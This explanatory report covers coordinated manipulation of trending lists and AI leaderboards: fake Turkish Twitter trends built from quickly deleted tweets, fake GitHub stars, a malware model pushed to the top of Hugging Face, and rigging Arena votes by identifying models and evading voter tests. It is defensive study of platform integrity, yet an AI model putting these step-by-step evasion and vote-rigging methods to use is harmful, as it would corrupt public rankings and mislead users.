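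Real people can also act alike without any plan. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that memes and viral hashtags align people's behaviour through emotion or shared identity. Pacheco and colleagues point to the share buttons on news sites, which produce identical messages from people who have never met. Some groups mix sincere and organised activity, and *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) notes that sincere activists may spread a government's campaign without knowing it.

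Almost any detector will look good if researchers test it by comparing bots with randomly chosen users, most of whom post very little. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends comparing bots with genuine users who post as often as they do. For a trending list, the best comparison group would be organised fans.

Platforms can also reduce the harm from their mistakes. Facebook gave accounts in SynchroTrap's groups a captcha or a text-message check, and cancelled only the actions that matched those of every other account in the group. The operator of a trending list can be milder still and leave a suspicious group's posts up but not count them. If the group turns out to be real fans, they lose a place on the list but keep their accounts. A protest movement, though, may have coordinated precisely to get that place.

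### Judging the trend instead of the accounts

Instead of sorting people into groups, a platform might check whether the trend as a whole looks natural. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media*, using hashtags that trended in the United States in 2013. They needed examples whose origin they knew, so they used advertising. Twitter labelled the places it sold on its trending list, so the researchers could compare 75 promoted hashtags with 852 organic ones.

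For each hashtag, the researchers took a 10% sample of public posts from two days before it trended to two days after. They calculated 487 features describing who posted, who retweeted or mentioned whom, the gaps between posts, the wording and the emotional tone. They recalculated each feature every 20 minutes over a six-hour window of posts, producing a series of values over time. Their program compared a new hashtag's series with those of known hashtags, allowing for differences in speed, and scored it by how many of its five closest matches were promoted.

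The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen promoted hashtag above a randomly chosen organic one. Guessing gives 50%. The program reached about 75% when a hashtag began trending and about 95% later. Early detection is harder because only about 15% of a promoted hashtag's posts, and 13% of an organic one's, appear before it trends. At that early stage, facts about the people posting helped most. Timing and the pattern of retweets and mentions became more useful as more people joined in.

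A detector with an AUC of 75% is not accurate enough to block trends automatically. For example, it could catch 60% of promoted hashtags while wrongly flagging 25% of organic ones, which on this data would mean 45 correct flags and 213 wrong ones. *Detection of Promoted Social Media Campaigns* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2021), a short version of the research first presented in 2016, gives 95% for early detection, but the longer paper reports that figure only for the period after trending.

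Some of the program's apparent errors were arguably correct. It flagged #madmen and #watchsuitstonight as promoted. Nobody had paid Twitter for them, but television and radio had advertised both, so the hashtags had real viewers as well as a campaign behind them. The program may also do worse against spammers, because it was trained on advertisements, and advertisers who buy a labelled place have no reason to disguise their posts.

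### Accounts run by language models

Rewording posts used to take time, but a language model can now do it for almost nothing. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that further training on social media posts makes a model's short English posts almost impossible to detect from the text alone, and recommends looking at accounts and networks as well. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) forecasts thousands of AI-run personas that remember their own histories, vary their tone and posting times, and adjust to whatever gets attention. Some of this has already begun. According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), recent studies show coordinated accounts changing their posting intervals and imitating the language of real communities.

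Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested which signals still work. They took real messages from up to 195 channels on Telegram, a messaging app, and added campaigns of five to 20 invented channels written by a language model. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts pushing a fictional claim. The researchers knew exactly which channels were fake, which is almost never possible with real campaigns. They measured each detector by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

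| Signal | Undisguised campaign | Disguised campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when copied | 0.36–0.53 when reworded |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 over six hours |
| Shared links | 1.00 with a common link | No use without one |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one vague post a day |

Comparing channels by meaning worked even when half of them wrote in Russian and half in English. It was much weaker against quiet campaigns than you would expect from the AUC, since an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake.

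However, a trending campaign needs a burst of posts, and spreading them over six hours would lower its score. In the earlier example using Instagram's formula, 400 accounts with one counted post each scored 0.0020 in an hour, twice as much as the popular hashtag. Spread evenly over six hours, the same posts would score only about 0.0002. The spammer could still spread them over one hour. That might defeat the Telegram timing detector, which compared two-minute intervals, but not a system like SynchroTrap with an hour-long window. With a longer window, though, more real people match by chance.

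Rewording the posts does not hide a campaign's shared target either, because every account has to use the same hashtag. People in a genuine crowd also share a hashtag, so the evidence of coordination becomes strong only when the same accounts appear together on several unrelated hashtags.

A campaign that uses language models still has to connect its accounts from internet addresses. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, 450 accounts posting photos of diet pills switched among a small set of addresses for a week. A shared address proves little by itself, because more than 100,000 people a day may log in through one, but it helps when combined with timing. These findings are from 2013, when attackers were already renting cloud servers. The Telegram experiment used only public messages, so it couldn't test whether addresses still reveal campaigns.

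Lowering the threshold to catch quiet campaigns also wrongly flags more real channels, and some kinds more than others. With the threshold set to find 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign, the meaning detector also flagged 16.6% of real channels. It flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views on geopolitics and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were very small, but the pattern makes sense because channels that relay the same sources resemble one another.

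Detection could get harder if genuine users also write with language models. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulation where one model wrote for both the campaign and the ordinary channels. The ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, and every detector failed. Real users will presumably use several models and have more varied things to say, so the simulation probably exaggerates the effect. In some runs, ordinary simulated channels repeated the campaign's claims in their own words, and the detector flagged many of them as part of the campaign.

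## How well do the defences of trending lists work?

People outside a platform can rarely tell how many fake topics reach its trending list, because a successful campaign looks like a real trend. In Turkey, however, attackers used posts so odd that researchers could count the fake trends years later. On the worst day they measured, in June 2019, about two thirds of the topics that reached the country's top five were fake.

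### Fake trends in Turkey

For *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019), Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues opened a decoy Twitter account and signed it up for a free-follower service that they suspected of stealing passwords. Over the next six months, somebody else used the account to post 563 tweets containing phrases that were about to trend, and quickly deleted them. The rest of each tweet was random Turkish words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel".

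Each attack followed the same steps:

1. Hundreds of accounts each posted the target phrase once, usually within the same minute.
2. The attackers deleted the tweets, mostly within ten minutes.
3. Twitter updated its list, as it did every five minutes, and the phrase appeared.
4. The attackers' client posted about the phrase. Anyone who clicked on it saw the client's posts and none of the gibberish.

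This worked because Twitter counted the tweets when they appeared but didn't check whether they still existed when it compiled the list. In 1,166 of the 1,650 cases that the researchers could time, the attackers had deleted all their tweets before the phrase reached the list.

To find older attacks, the researchers used the Internet Archive's copy of a 1% sample of all tweets, which recorded deletions. They labelled thousands of trends by hand, then wrote a simple rule that classed a trend as fake if the sample contained at least four deleted gibberish tweets about it and more than 45% of the gibberish tweets about it had been deleted. Four tweets in a 1% sample correspond to roughly 400 on Twitter as a whole. When the researchers tested the rule on later trends, it found 98.9% of the fakes and flagged no genuine trends. In data from June 2015 to September 2019, it found 19,485 fake trending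 phrases and 108,682 accounts that had pushed them.

The researchers also recorded Twitter's top 50 trends every five minutes from 18 June to 1 September 2019. On an average day, fake trends made up 47.5% of the topics that reached Turkey's top five and 19.7% of those that reached the global top ten. These are minimum figures, because a 1% sample misses some attacks. But Istanbul reran its mayoral election that June, so fake trends may have been unusually common that summer. Over the four years, they made up only 6.6% of Turkey's top 50, partly because attackers aimed for the highest places.

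Fake trends typically reached the list about five minutes after people posted about them, compared with 63 minutes for other topics. They also stayed longer, for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other topics that entered in the top ten. The researchers estimate that 94.8% of attacks succeeded, but their method would have missed failed attacks that used too few accounts.

### Why Twitter's filters missed the attacks

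The attacks could pass all the main filters that platforms apply before counting posts. Each account posted only once, so a limit on each user's contribution would not have removed anything. Because the tweets used random words, few were near-duplicates. Many accounts were also old and belonged to real people.

Elmas and colleagues examined 1,031 accounts that were still attacking in March 2019. They judged 486 to be human-looking because they wrote original posts and had conversations, while 304 were dormant and 157 only retweeted others. They suspect most of the human-looking accounts were compromised. For example, 104 of them posted slogans supporting the opposition, but 43 of those had also posted and deleted a hashtag meaning "We love Erdoğan", Turkey's president. The researchers contacted 13 owners, who either didn't know about the attacks or hadn't managed to stop them. Some didn't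 think the attacks mattered much, since the attackers deleted the tweets quickly.

The attackers left one weakness by reusing their accounts. Linking accounts that had joined the same attacks revealed six large groups. One had pushed 80 trends for the governing party and 80 for its main rival, which suggests its operators were selling a service. Methods such as CopyCatch and SynchroTrap look for this kind of repeated cooperation, but they would need to include deleted posts.

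Twitter may also have recognised some of the fake activity. It published an estimate of how many tweets discussed each trend. In the 1% sample, fake trends had more undeleted tweets than other trends, with medians of 166 and 64. In Twitter's estimates they had fewer, with medians of about 18,000 for fake trends and 27,000 for the others. Twitter may have excluded bot-like accounts from its estimates but still let the topics trend. This evidence is indirect, because Twitter didn't explain how it calculated the estimates.

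### Twitter's response

Elmas and colleagues told Twitter about the attacks in July 2019, and Twitter acknowledged that the attacks existed. They contacted Twitter again in June 2020, and it replied that it would forward the details to the relevant team. The attacks were still going on in February 2021.

In July 2020, 55% of the 108,682 accounts were still on Twitter, including 72% of those that had attacked in 2019. This is only partly a failure, because many of the accounts belonged to victims, whom a ban would have wrongly punished.

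Twitter did remove many accounts in bulk, but the attackers soon replaced them each time. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) extended the data to 2022 and found about 212,000 attacking accounts and at least six purges since June 2018. The replacements were often accounts that were already old. Among the accounts that Twitter hadn't suspended, 65% made their first known attack more than a year after they were created, and only 14% within three months. Elmas thinks the attackers either kept a reserve of accounts or bought them from someone who did, perhaps because Twitter filtered out posts from new ones.

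The purges seem to have reduced the number of fake trends for a while:

| Period | Average fake share of Turkey's daily top five |
|---|---|
| June–September 2019 | 47% |
| 2020 | 21% |
| January–November 2021 | 30% |
| March 2022 | 10% |
| November 2022 | 20% |
| Early 2023, up to 7 April | 9% at weekends, up to 35% on other days |

More than 10,000 accounts stopped attacking in October and November 2021. The share of trends that were fake fell to a third of its earlier level by March 2022, but then doubled in eight months. The low figure for 2020 may have had less to do with Twitter, because the pandemic lockdowns could have reduced demand for fake trends. All these figures are probably too low, since they depend on a 1% sample, but the rises and falls should be more reliable.

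The deletion flaw was still there in February 2023, more than three years after Twitter was first told about it. That month, 200 accounts posted the same phrase within one minute, accusing Elon Musk of ruining Twitter, and then deleted their tweets. The phrase reached first place in Turkey and eighth in the world. By then, Elmas had also seen such attacks in Brazil and the United States. His measurements end in April 2023, shortly before Twitter became X, and the company may have fixed the flaw since.

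### What an attacker gains

These attacks would hardly be worth the trouble if attackers wanted other people to post about their topics. Schlessinger and colleagues estimated that trending brought a topic one extra post a minute. At that rate, a fake trend that stayed on the list for 105 minutes would gain about 100 posts, and fewer in practice because the effect faded quickly. Rising from the top 50 to the top ten added only about 4%, which could have been due to chance.

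But many clients wanted readers more than posts. Of 6,566 fake trends from 2019, Elmas and colleagues classified 2,131 as illicit advertising, including 1,421 for betting sites. A betting site can make money from someone who clicks on a trend but never posts about it. Schlessinger and colleagues had no data on how many people saw or clicked on the trends, so their estimate leaves out this benefit, which could be large. *A Study of "Churn" in Tweets and Real-Time Search Queries (Extended Version)* (2012) reports that searches for a topic rose sharply while it was on Twitter's trending list. Trending topics often became the most searched terms on the site, then lost that traffic soon after leaving the list.

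A trending list can also spread a campaign beyond its supporters. In the Indian data, people who seemed to have found a hashtag through the list had fewer followers than those who had seen it from someone they followed. But they introduced it to about 40% of their followers, compared with 20% for the other group. This matters to a political party, which gains little by showing a slogan to people who already agree with it.

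A few attacks also succeeded far beyond the average. In September 2018, attackers used the method to push a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out". The hashtag caused a public controversy, and several academic studies later treated it as a spontaneous expression of public feeling. If each attempt takes few resources, an attacker can make many that fail to spread in order to get one success like this.

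### Fake stars on GitHub

Similar attacks happen on sites that rank software. GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, has a page of trending projects and lets users star projects, which works like a bookmark or a like. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and did almost nothing else. The other, which they searched for with CopyCatch, was a group of at least 50 accounts and ten projects, where at least 25 of the accounts had starred each project within 30 days.

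Researchers found six million suspected fake stars on GitHub and 18,617 projects that had probably run campaigns to get them. By January 2025, 90% of those projects were gone from the site, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. Most of the missing projects had names that suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and were probably disguised malware. Only 57% of the accounts used in the campaigns were gone, so many were still available for another.

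Only 78 of the projects, or 0.42%, appeared on GitHub's trending page. He and colleagues take this as a sign that GitHub's algorithm filters out most fake popularity, but it may filter out less than the figure suggests. Their record of the trending page covered only five programming languages, so they probably missed some cases. Many campaigns may also never have tried to trend. Sellers usually offered stars in batches of 50 or 100, which may be enough to make a malicious project look trustworthy to someone who finds it through a search. The 0.42% is therefore not comparable with the 94.8% success rate in Turkey, where the attackers were clearly aiming for the list.

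Fake stars were cheap but brought little lasting attention. In July 2024 one seller charged 12 cents per star with a minimum order of 50, so the smallest order cost $6. A 1% increase in a project's fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in real stars the next month, about a fifth of the increase associated with 1% more real stars. After two months, projects with more fake stars tended to gain fewer real ones. The fake stars may not have caused this decline, since people with weak projects may be more likely to buy stars. Either way, someone spreading malware doesn't need attention to last two months.

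### A fake model at the top of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, also has a trending list. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in the project at the top of that list (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The project imitated a real OpenAI release called Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. Users who followed the project's instructions ran a file that, on Windows, installed a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency.

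The project had reached first place with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Of the accounts that liked it, 504 had names consisting of a first name, a last name and digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and digits. Real people are unlikely to account for 657 of the 667 likes, though some do choose names like these. HiddenLayer concluded that the attackers had almost certainly inflated both the downloads and the likes, but it didn't establish which had moved the project up the list. The number of victims is unclear because many of the downloads were probably automated.

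Some of the same accounts followed another user, who had uploaded six projects containing nearly identical malware two weeks earlier. A search for accounts that act together might have connected the two campaigns. Hugging Face removed the fake project after HiddenLayer reported it, but by then it had reached the top of the list.

### What raises an attacker's cost

Many defences make attacks harder without stopping them, because attackers change their methods. Before 2015, campaigns in Turkey often used repetitive comments or famous quotations. Twitter began restricting these in 2014. Attackers later switched to random words, and Elmas and colleagues suspect the restrictions were the reason. Filtering out new accounts encouraged attackers to use old ones, and the purges encouraged them to keep spare accounts.

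Checking whether posts still exist should protect trending lists better, because quick deletion made compromised accounts so useful. If attackers had to leave the posts up, the owners might notice them, other users could report them, and anyone who clicked on the trend would see the gibberish. Reddit already ranks threads by the votes that exist when it calculates the ranking, so withdrawn votes don't count. Attackers could still use accounts that their owners no longer check, but they would have fewer to choose from.

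Elmas and colleagues suggest that Twitter could also penalise a topic heavily for each deleted post. This would be risky, because opponents of a protest could post its hashtag from hundreds of accounts, delete the posts and push a genuine topic off the list. Subtracting deleted posts from the count, without a further penalty, would avoid the problem.

For GitHub, He and colleagues propose giving more weight to stars from active users and from developers who actually use the software. Sellers of stars would then need accounts with convincing histories. GitHub could also quietly ignore suspicious stars, so that buyers paid for nothing. Neither change would keep malware off the site, because attackers who can't get one page onto a trending list can publish thousands of pages instead. In December 2026, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić,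 2026) reported a campaign that was still leading users of both sites to malware.

A platform can also make attackers lose the accounts they use in each attack, but Twitter didn't do this in Turkey. Elmas found that about 40% of the accounts had disappeared by February 2023, whether he had seen them attack once or more than 20 times, so attacking again seemed to add little risk of losing an account. If Twitter had locked every account it caught until the owner changed the password, the attackers would have needed new accounts for the next trend. The owners would have lost a few minutes, and most would have learned that someone else was using their account.

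## Can vote-based AI leaderboards be defended in the same way?

Arena has much the same problem as a trending list, because many unvetted accounts feed one public ranking. But it has a protection that trending lists lack, which is that it hides the models' names until people have voted. If voters couldn't tell the models apart, the people running a campaign wouldn't know which answer to vote for.

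Models have recognisable ways of writing. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models they tested. Arena can make this harder, but it has to assume that some voters know which model they are voting for.

### How many false votes it takes

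Huang and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and then worked on defences with its staff, some of whom became co-authors. They tested their attacks on a simulated copy of the leaderboard, built from 1,670,250 real votes by 477,322 users on 129 models. The paper, published in January 2025, includes a note from Arena saying it wasn't aware of any attempt to manipulate the real ranking. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, since Arena might have missed a careful campaign.

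The simulated attacker repeatedly requested comparisons, voted for the favoured model whenever it seemed to appear, and skipped the rest. The researchers counted every comparison as an interaction, whether or not the attacker voted, and had the attacker misjudge 5% of cases.

| Change in the simulated ranking | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth place to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Fifth place to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
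| Second place to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| First place down to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Interactions far outnumber votes because a given model appeared in only about one comparison in 65. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer real votes to outweigh. The last-place model had 2,443 votes, while the fifth-place model had 47,703.

Arena's text leaderboard now has more than five times as many votes as the simulation, but also more than three times as many models, so the average model has less than twice as many votes. New models have far fewer. Arena's current policy allows it to list a model after 1,000 votes, though it usually waits for more. In the earlier example, 200 false votes raised a model with 10,000 votes by about 7 points. For a model with 1,000 votes, 20 false votes would have the same effect. Readers could see from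 Arena's rank spread that the new model's score was very uncertain, but its headline rank would still change.

### Votes on other models

An attacker can move a favoured model up the leaderboard without waiting for it to appear in a comparison. Arena fits all the Bradley–Terry scores together, so a vote on one pair can affect other models' scores. If the favoured model is just behind a rival, false votes against the rival in other comparisons lower the rival's score, and enough of them will put the favoured model ahead.

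In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on about 1.7 million Arena votes. With 20,000 interactions, an attacker who voted falsely only when the favoured model appeared raised it by about four places on average, while one who used every comparison raised it by about ten. In another test, the favoured model never appeared and still rose five or six places. A few hundred votes were enough to raise some models.

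The main tests used six small models that were not among the leaders, so they are weaker evidence about the top of the leaderboard. They do suggest that ordinary voting won't cancel out a campaign. When Min and colleagues added 100,000 votes from other users, the promoted model lost only about one place.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains this weakness by comparing Arena with the Borda count, an old voting system in which each voter ranks all the candidates. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets three points, the second two and the third one. Earlier research showed that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to many people's preferences implicitly applies the Borda count, because it ranks candidates by how often people prefer them to the alternatives.

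A well-known flaw of the Borda count is that voters can help their favourite candidate by ranking its main rival last. Suppose first place earns three points, second place two and third place one. If three voters rank the candidates B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C, B wins by 13 points to 12. If A's two supporters instead pretend to prefer C to B and vote A, C, B, B falls to 11 points and A wins with 12, even though every voter ranks A in the same place as before.

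Fleisig and colleagues tested this kind of strategic voting on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. They added up to 10,000 false votes for each favoured model. An attacker who calculated the best choice in every comparison could raise a model by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models could rise more than ten places. A much simpler attack was to vote for the favoured model if it appeared and otherwise for the weaker of the two models shown. This raised models by up to 15 places.

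Gaining two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total, so manipulating a leaderboard with ten times the votes would take about ten times as many. Models just below a cluster of models with similar scores were the easiest to move. This is a problem for Arena, whose top 15 text models were all within 34 points of one another in November 2026.

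These results assume that the attacker can identify the models. The researchers' methods did this with over 80% precision for most models that anyone can download, but only 40–50% for closed ones, where guessing would have given 25%. Most leading models are closed. But Huang and colleagues did much better on closed models, so the difficulty of identifying them is unlikely to protect leaderboards for long.

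Fleisig and colleagues suggest weakening the attack by changing how Arena combines votes. Nauru, a Pacific island country, uses a variant of the Borda count in which a first choice earns one point, a second choice half a point and a third choice a third of a point. In the example above, B would win by 4 points to 3.5 if everyone voted honestly. If A's supporters ranked B last, B would still win by about 3.7 to 3.5, because moving a candidate from second to third makes little difference under this rule. Researchers have documented strategic voting in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, but the same tactics seem less effective in Nauru.

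The proposed version for AI leaderboards gives more weight to wins by models that do well overall. Fleisig and colleagues tested it only against people who add extra models to the leaderboard, so it is not yet clear how well it would resist false votes.

### What an attack costs

Huang and colleagues compare defences by how much they add to an attacker's bill:

cost = accounts needed × price of an account + interactions × cost of each + fixed cost

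The number of accounts needed is the number of interactions divided by the limit per account, rounded up. The fixed cost is what the attacker spends learning to recognise the models.

The simulated rise from fifth place to first needed 206,000 interactions. On a leaderboard with no defences, one account would be enough and each interaction would cost almost nothing, so the attacker would pay only the fixed cost, which the researchers put at no more than $440. Arena has always had some defences, so the attack would always have cost more there.

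| Defence | Accounts needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $440 |
| Limit of 100 interactions per account | 2,060 | $440 plus the price of 2,060 accounts |
| A new prompt for every interaction | 1 | $453,000 |

The effect of a rate limit depends on the price of accounts. At $1 each, 2,060 accounts would add $2,060 to an attacker's costs. If Arena required a verified phone number and the price rose to $10, they would add $20,600. (Both prices are illustrative.) Honest voters already have an email address or a phone, so verification is easy for them, although some may vote differently or stay away if they can't be anonymous.

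A limit of 100 votes would affect few honest users. Users in the 2025 simulation data cast an average of 3.5 votes each, and the longest voting session in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* had 118. A limit of ten would force the attacker to find 20,600 accounts, but it would also cut off some of Arena's most active voters.

The formula treats the limit as a lifetime total. If the limit were 100 a day, an attacker with only 100 accounts could finish in 21 days. Unlike trend spam, false votes don't have to arrive in a burst, so the attacker would lose nothing by going slowly.

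But a slow campaign also gives the operator time to detect it. Even a system as slow as Facebook's SynchroTrap would be fast enough for a leaderboard, because the operator can remove false votes whenever it finds them and recalculate the scores.

A captcha on every vote would raise the cost of each interaction, though probably not by much. If a service solved captchas for half a cent each, 206,000 of them would cost about $1,000.

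The operator could, at least in theory, make an attack more expensive by ignoring or downgrading any prompt that someone has used before. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attacker would spend up to $2.20 preparing each new prompt, or $453,200 for the whole campaign. That is about a tenth of the total traded on Polymarket's October 2026 contract, so it would make little sense for most gamblers, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

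The real cost would probably be lower. Min and colleagues found that they could still identify models using prompts they hadn't prepared for, so an attacker using such prompts wouldn't have to pay $2.20 each time. A developer promoting its own model can recognise that model's answers much more easily than an outsider can.

The number of interactions also depends on how often the favoured model appears. As of April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed it, for example, to show new and leading models more often than others. The current policy no longer gives that example but still allows Arena to adjust how often models appear. If a model appeared in one comparison in 20, casting 3,127 votes for it would take only about 62,500 interactions.

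### Testing each voter

An operator can also look for voters who behave strangely. In the simulated attack with 2,060 accounts, each account would cast only one or two votes, too few to reveal much, but it would stand out by skipping about 98 comparisons. Fleisig and colleagues recommend preventing people from viewing many comparisons without voting on them.

Min and colleagues tested a similar rule that suspends anyone who makes the same choice too many times in a row, counting a skip as a choice. Even when it allowed 100 repeats, the rule removed about 80% of the gain achieved by an attacker who skipped every comparison without the favoured model. However, an attacker can avoid the rule by voting at random in those comparisons.

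Huang and colleagues propose a test that can catch the random voter too. For each of a voter's choices, the operator estimates the probability that an ordinary person would have made it, based on past votes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the voter's whole record, L. The test then calculates

T = −2 ln(L)

which is higher for more unusual records. Finally, the operator simulates many ordinary voters and counts how many have a T at least as high. If fewer than 1% do, the test flags the account.

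Suppose someone judges ten comparisons, and in each one 70% of ordinary voters prefer the stronger model. A typical voter would choose the weaker model three times, for a T of 12.2. Someone who chose it eight times would have a T of 20.7. Only about 0.16% of ordinary voters would score that high, so the test would flag this person. Someone following Fleisig and colleagues' simple rule would usually choose the weaker model and so produce this kind of record.

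The test needs enough votes to work. After three votes in this example, it couldn't flag even someone who had backed the weaker model every time, because 2.7% of ordinary voters would do the same. Many real users cast three votes or fewer, so an attacker with plenty of accounts could cast too few votes from each for the test to work. But an operator who had already linked a group of accounts, for example by their addresses and timing, could test all their votes together.

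Attackers can also beat the test by copying the public ranking. Arena publishes its scores, which show how often ordinary voters prefer one model to another. An attacker can therefore vote like everyone else on most pairs and lie only when the favoured model appears. If it appears once in 65 comparisons, the lies barely change T. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the test caught attackers who chose at random between other models, but those who followed the public ranking easily avoided detection.

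An attacker who wants to use every comparison can't copy the ranking all the time, but copying it occasionally may be enough to avoid detection. In one of Min and colleagues' tests, casting ordinary votes about a fifth of the time cut the detection rate to 20%, while the attacker kept more than 85% of the gain.

### Publishing slightly wrong scores

To detect copying, Huang and colleagues propose that the operator keep the true scores secret and add a small random amount to each published one. Honest voters judge the answers in front of them, so their votes still fit the true scores. Attackers who copy the public ranking also copy its errors. The operator can then check which set of scores makes an account's votes more likely.

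Small errors in the published table do little to expose attackers, though. Suppose model A truly leads model B by 20 points, but the table puts B ahead by 10. Ordinary voters would choose A 53% of the time, and an attacker copying the table would choose it 49%. If every comparison were like this one, the attacker's account would need to cast about 1,200 votes, on average, before its record was 100 times more likely under the published scores than under the true ones. If A truly led by 100 points and the table put B ahead by 100, about 30 votes would be enough, but errors that large would make the table useless to readers.

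Huang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they measured how far the added errors moved each model in the published table. Larger errors made attackers easier to detect but moved models further from their true places.

Even tiny errors would matter at the top of Arena, where only 7 points separated first place from second in November 2026. They could put the wrong model first and send gamblers' money to the wrong people. Arena also publishes its ranking code and some of its voting data, which anyone could use to estimate the true scores and spot false ones more easily. Arena would therefore have to choose between publishing this material and using false scores as a trap.

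### Filtering votes instead of voters

Attackers with many accounts can keep each one inconspicuous, so Min and colleagues also tried filtering individual votes. Their filter predicts each result from the existing scores and discards a vote if the winner was a clear underdog. When it discarded wins by models with less than a 30% chance of winning, the two attacks that used every comparison still raised the target model by six and seven places respectively. When it discarded only wins by models with less than a 10% chance, the gains were ten and nine places.

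This filter would be a poor choice for Arena because it does nothing where attackers have the most to gain. A 70% chance of winning requires a lead of about 147 points, and Arena's leading models are much closer than that, so the filter would accept every false vote between them.

The filter also removes honest votes. If honest voters prefer one model to another 75% of the time, the filter removes the other 25% of new votes, and the stronger model appears to win every time. Over time, this would exaggerate the differences between models and make early mistakes in the ranking harder to correct.

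### Honest votes on chosen questions

A campaign can raise a model's rank without casting false votes. Its members find a subject or language in which the model does especially well, ask many questions in it, and vote for whichever answer they think is better. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic prompting. The campaign doesn't need to know which model wrote which answer, because the model it is promoting will win more often than usual on these questions.

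The researchers simulated this by finding each model's best language in the Arena data and adding up to 10,000 copies of real votes in that language. The largest rises were 15 places: Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and a small Llama model from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. As few as 500 extra prompts changed some ranks. An operator might notice a sudden increase in Hungarian prompts, but other categories would be less obvious. When the researchers grouped prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematical content, models still rose by up to 14 places.

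The simulation probably exaggerates what a real campaign could achieve. It included languages with as few as 20 comparisons, and a model can easily do well in 20 comparisons by luck. Copying those votes hundreds of times makes that luck look like a large advantage. The researchers also found that models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer comparisons, which fits this explanation. A real campaign would have to collect new votes, and some of the advantage would disappear.

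Even so, the defences against false votes don't work here. The voter test flags people whose choices differ from ordinary voters' choices, but the people in this kind of campaign choose as ordinary voters would if they saw the same answers. Rate limits and verified accounts would force a campaign to recruit more people, but wouldn't stop a company from asking its thousands of employees to try a few maths questions each. It's also hard to say what rule the employees would be breaking, since Arena tells users they are welcome to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. A campaign could also look much like a real group of Hungarian users who had just discovered the site.

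So the operator has to change how it counts votes. Suppose a model has 10,000 votes, all against opponents of equal strength. It wins 50% of the 9,900 in English and 70% of the 100 in Hungarian, or 50.2% overall. A campaign that adds 2,000 Hungarian votes with the same 70% win rate would raise the overall win rate to 53.5% and the model's score by about 23 points, more than three times the gap between Arena's top two models in November 2026. If Arena always gave Hungarian 1% of the weight, however many Hungarian votes came in, the model would stay at 50.2%.

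Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and weighting the groups evenly. With only these two groups, equal weights would be a mistake. The model's average would jump to 60% before any campaign began, and half of its score would depend on 100 Hungarian votes, which a campaign could easily outnumber with false ones. Weights based on what people normally ask would be safer, but someone has to decide what is normal and update the weights as genuine use changes. The groups also have to match the campaign's choice of subject, because weighting by language wouldn't counter a flood of English maths questions.

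Another proposal avoids fixed groups by measuring how similar the prompts and answers are. Each additional vote on similar material would then have less effect, so a campaign would need to cover many different subjects to keep raising a model's score. Fleisig and colleagues worked out the mathematics but didn't test it, and they warn that the calculation could require a lot of computing power.

They also point out that strategic prompts can do harm beyond the leaderboard, because researchers and developers sometimes reuse Arena's prompts to test other models. If a campaign has filled the collection with questions that suit one model, those tests will favour similar models.

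### Arena's defences in late 2026

Arena already uses several of these defences. According to Huang and colleagues, by January 2025 it had protection against bots, rate limits and a way to detect malicious users, and it was adding captchas and logins. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records later changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Stronger filters for repeated prompts and for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity |
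| September 2025 | A filter for users with statistically unusual voting patterns |
| January 2026 | More consistent use of the filters across all votes, and removal of repeated votes in the image and video rankings |
| March 2026 | Votes on videos only from the person who wrote the prompt |
| May 2026 | Votes from some ordinary chats added to the rankings |

The filter for repeated prompts removes about 10% of all votes by capping how many count for each of the most common 0.5% of prompts. This is much milder than rejecting every previously used prompt, so it costs attackers far less than the $2.20 per interaction in Huang and colleagues' estimate. It still stops a campaign from relying on a handful of prompts, and it spares honest users who happen to ask the same thing as someone else.

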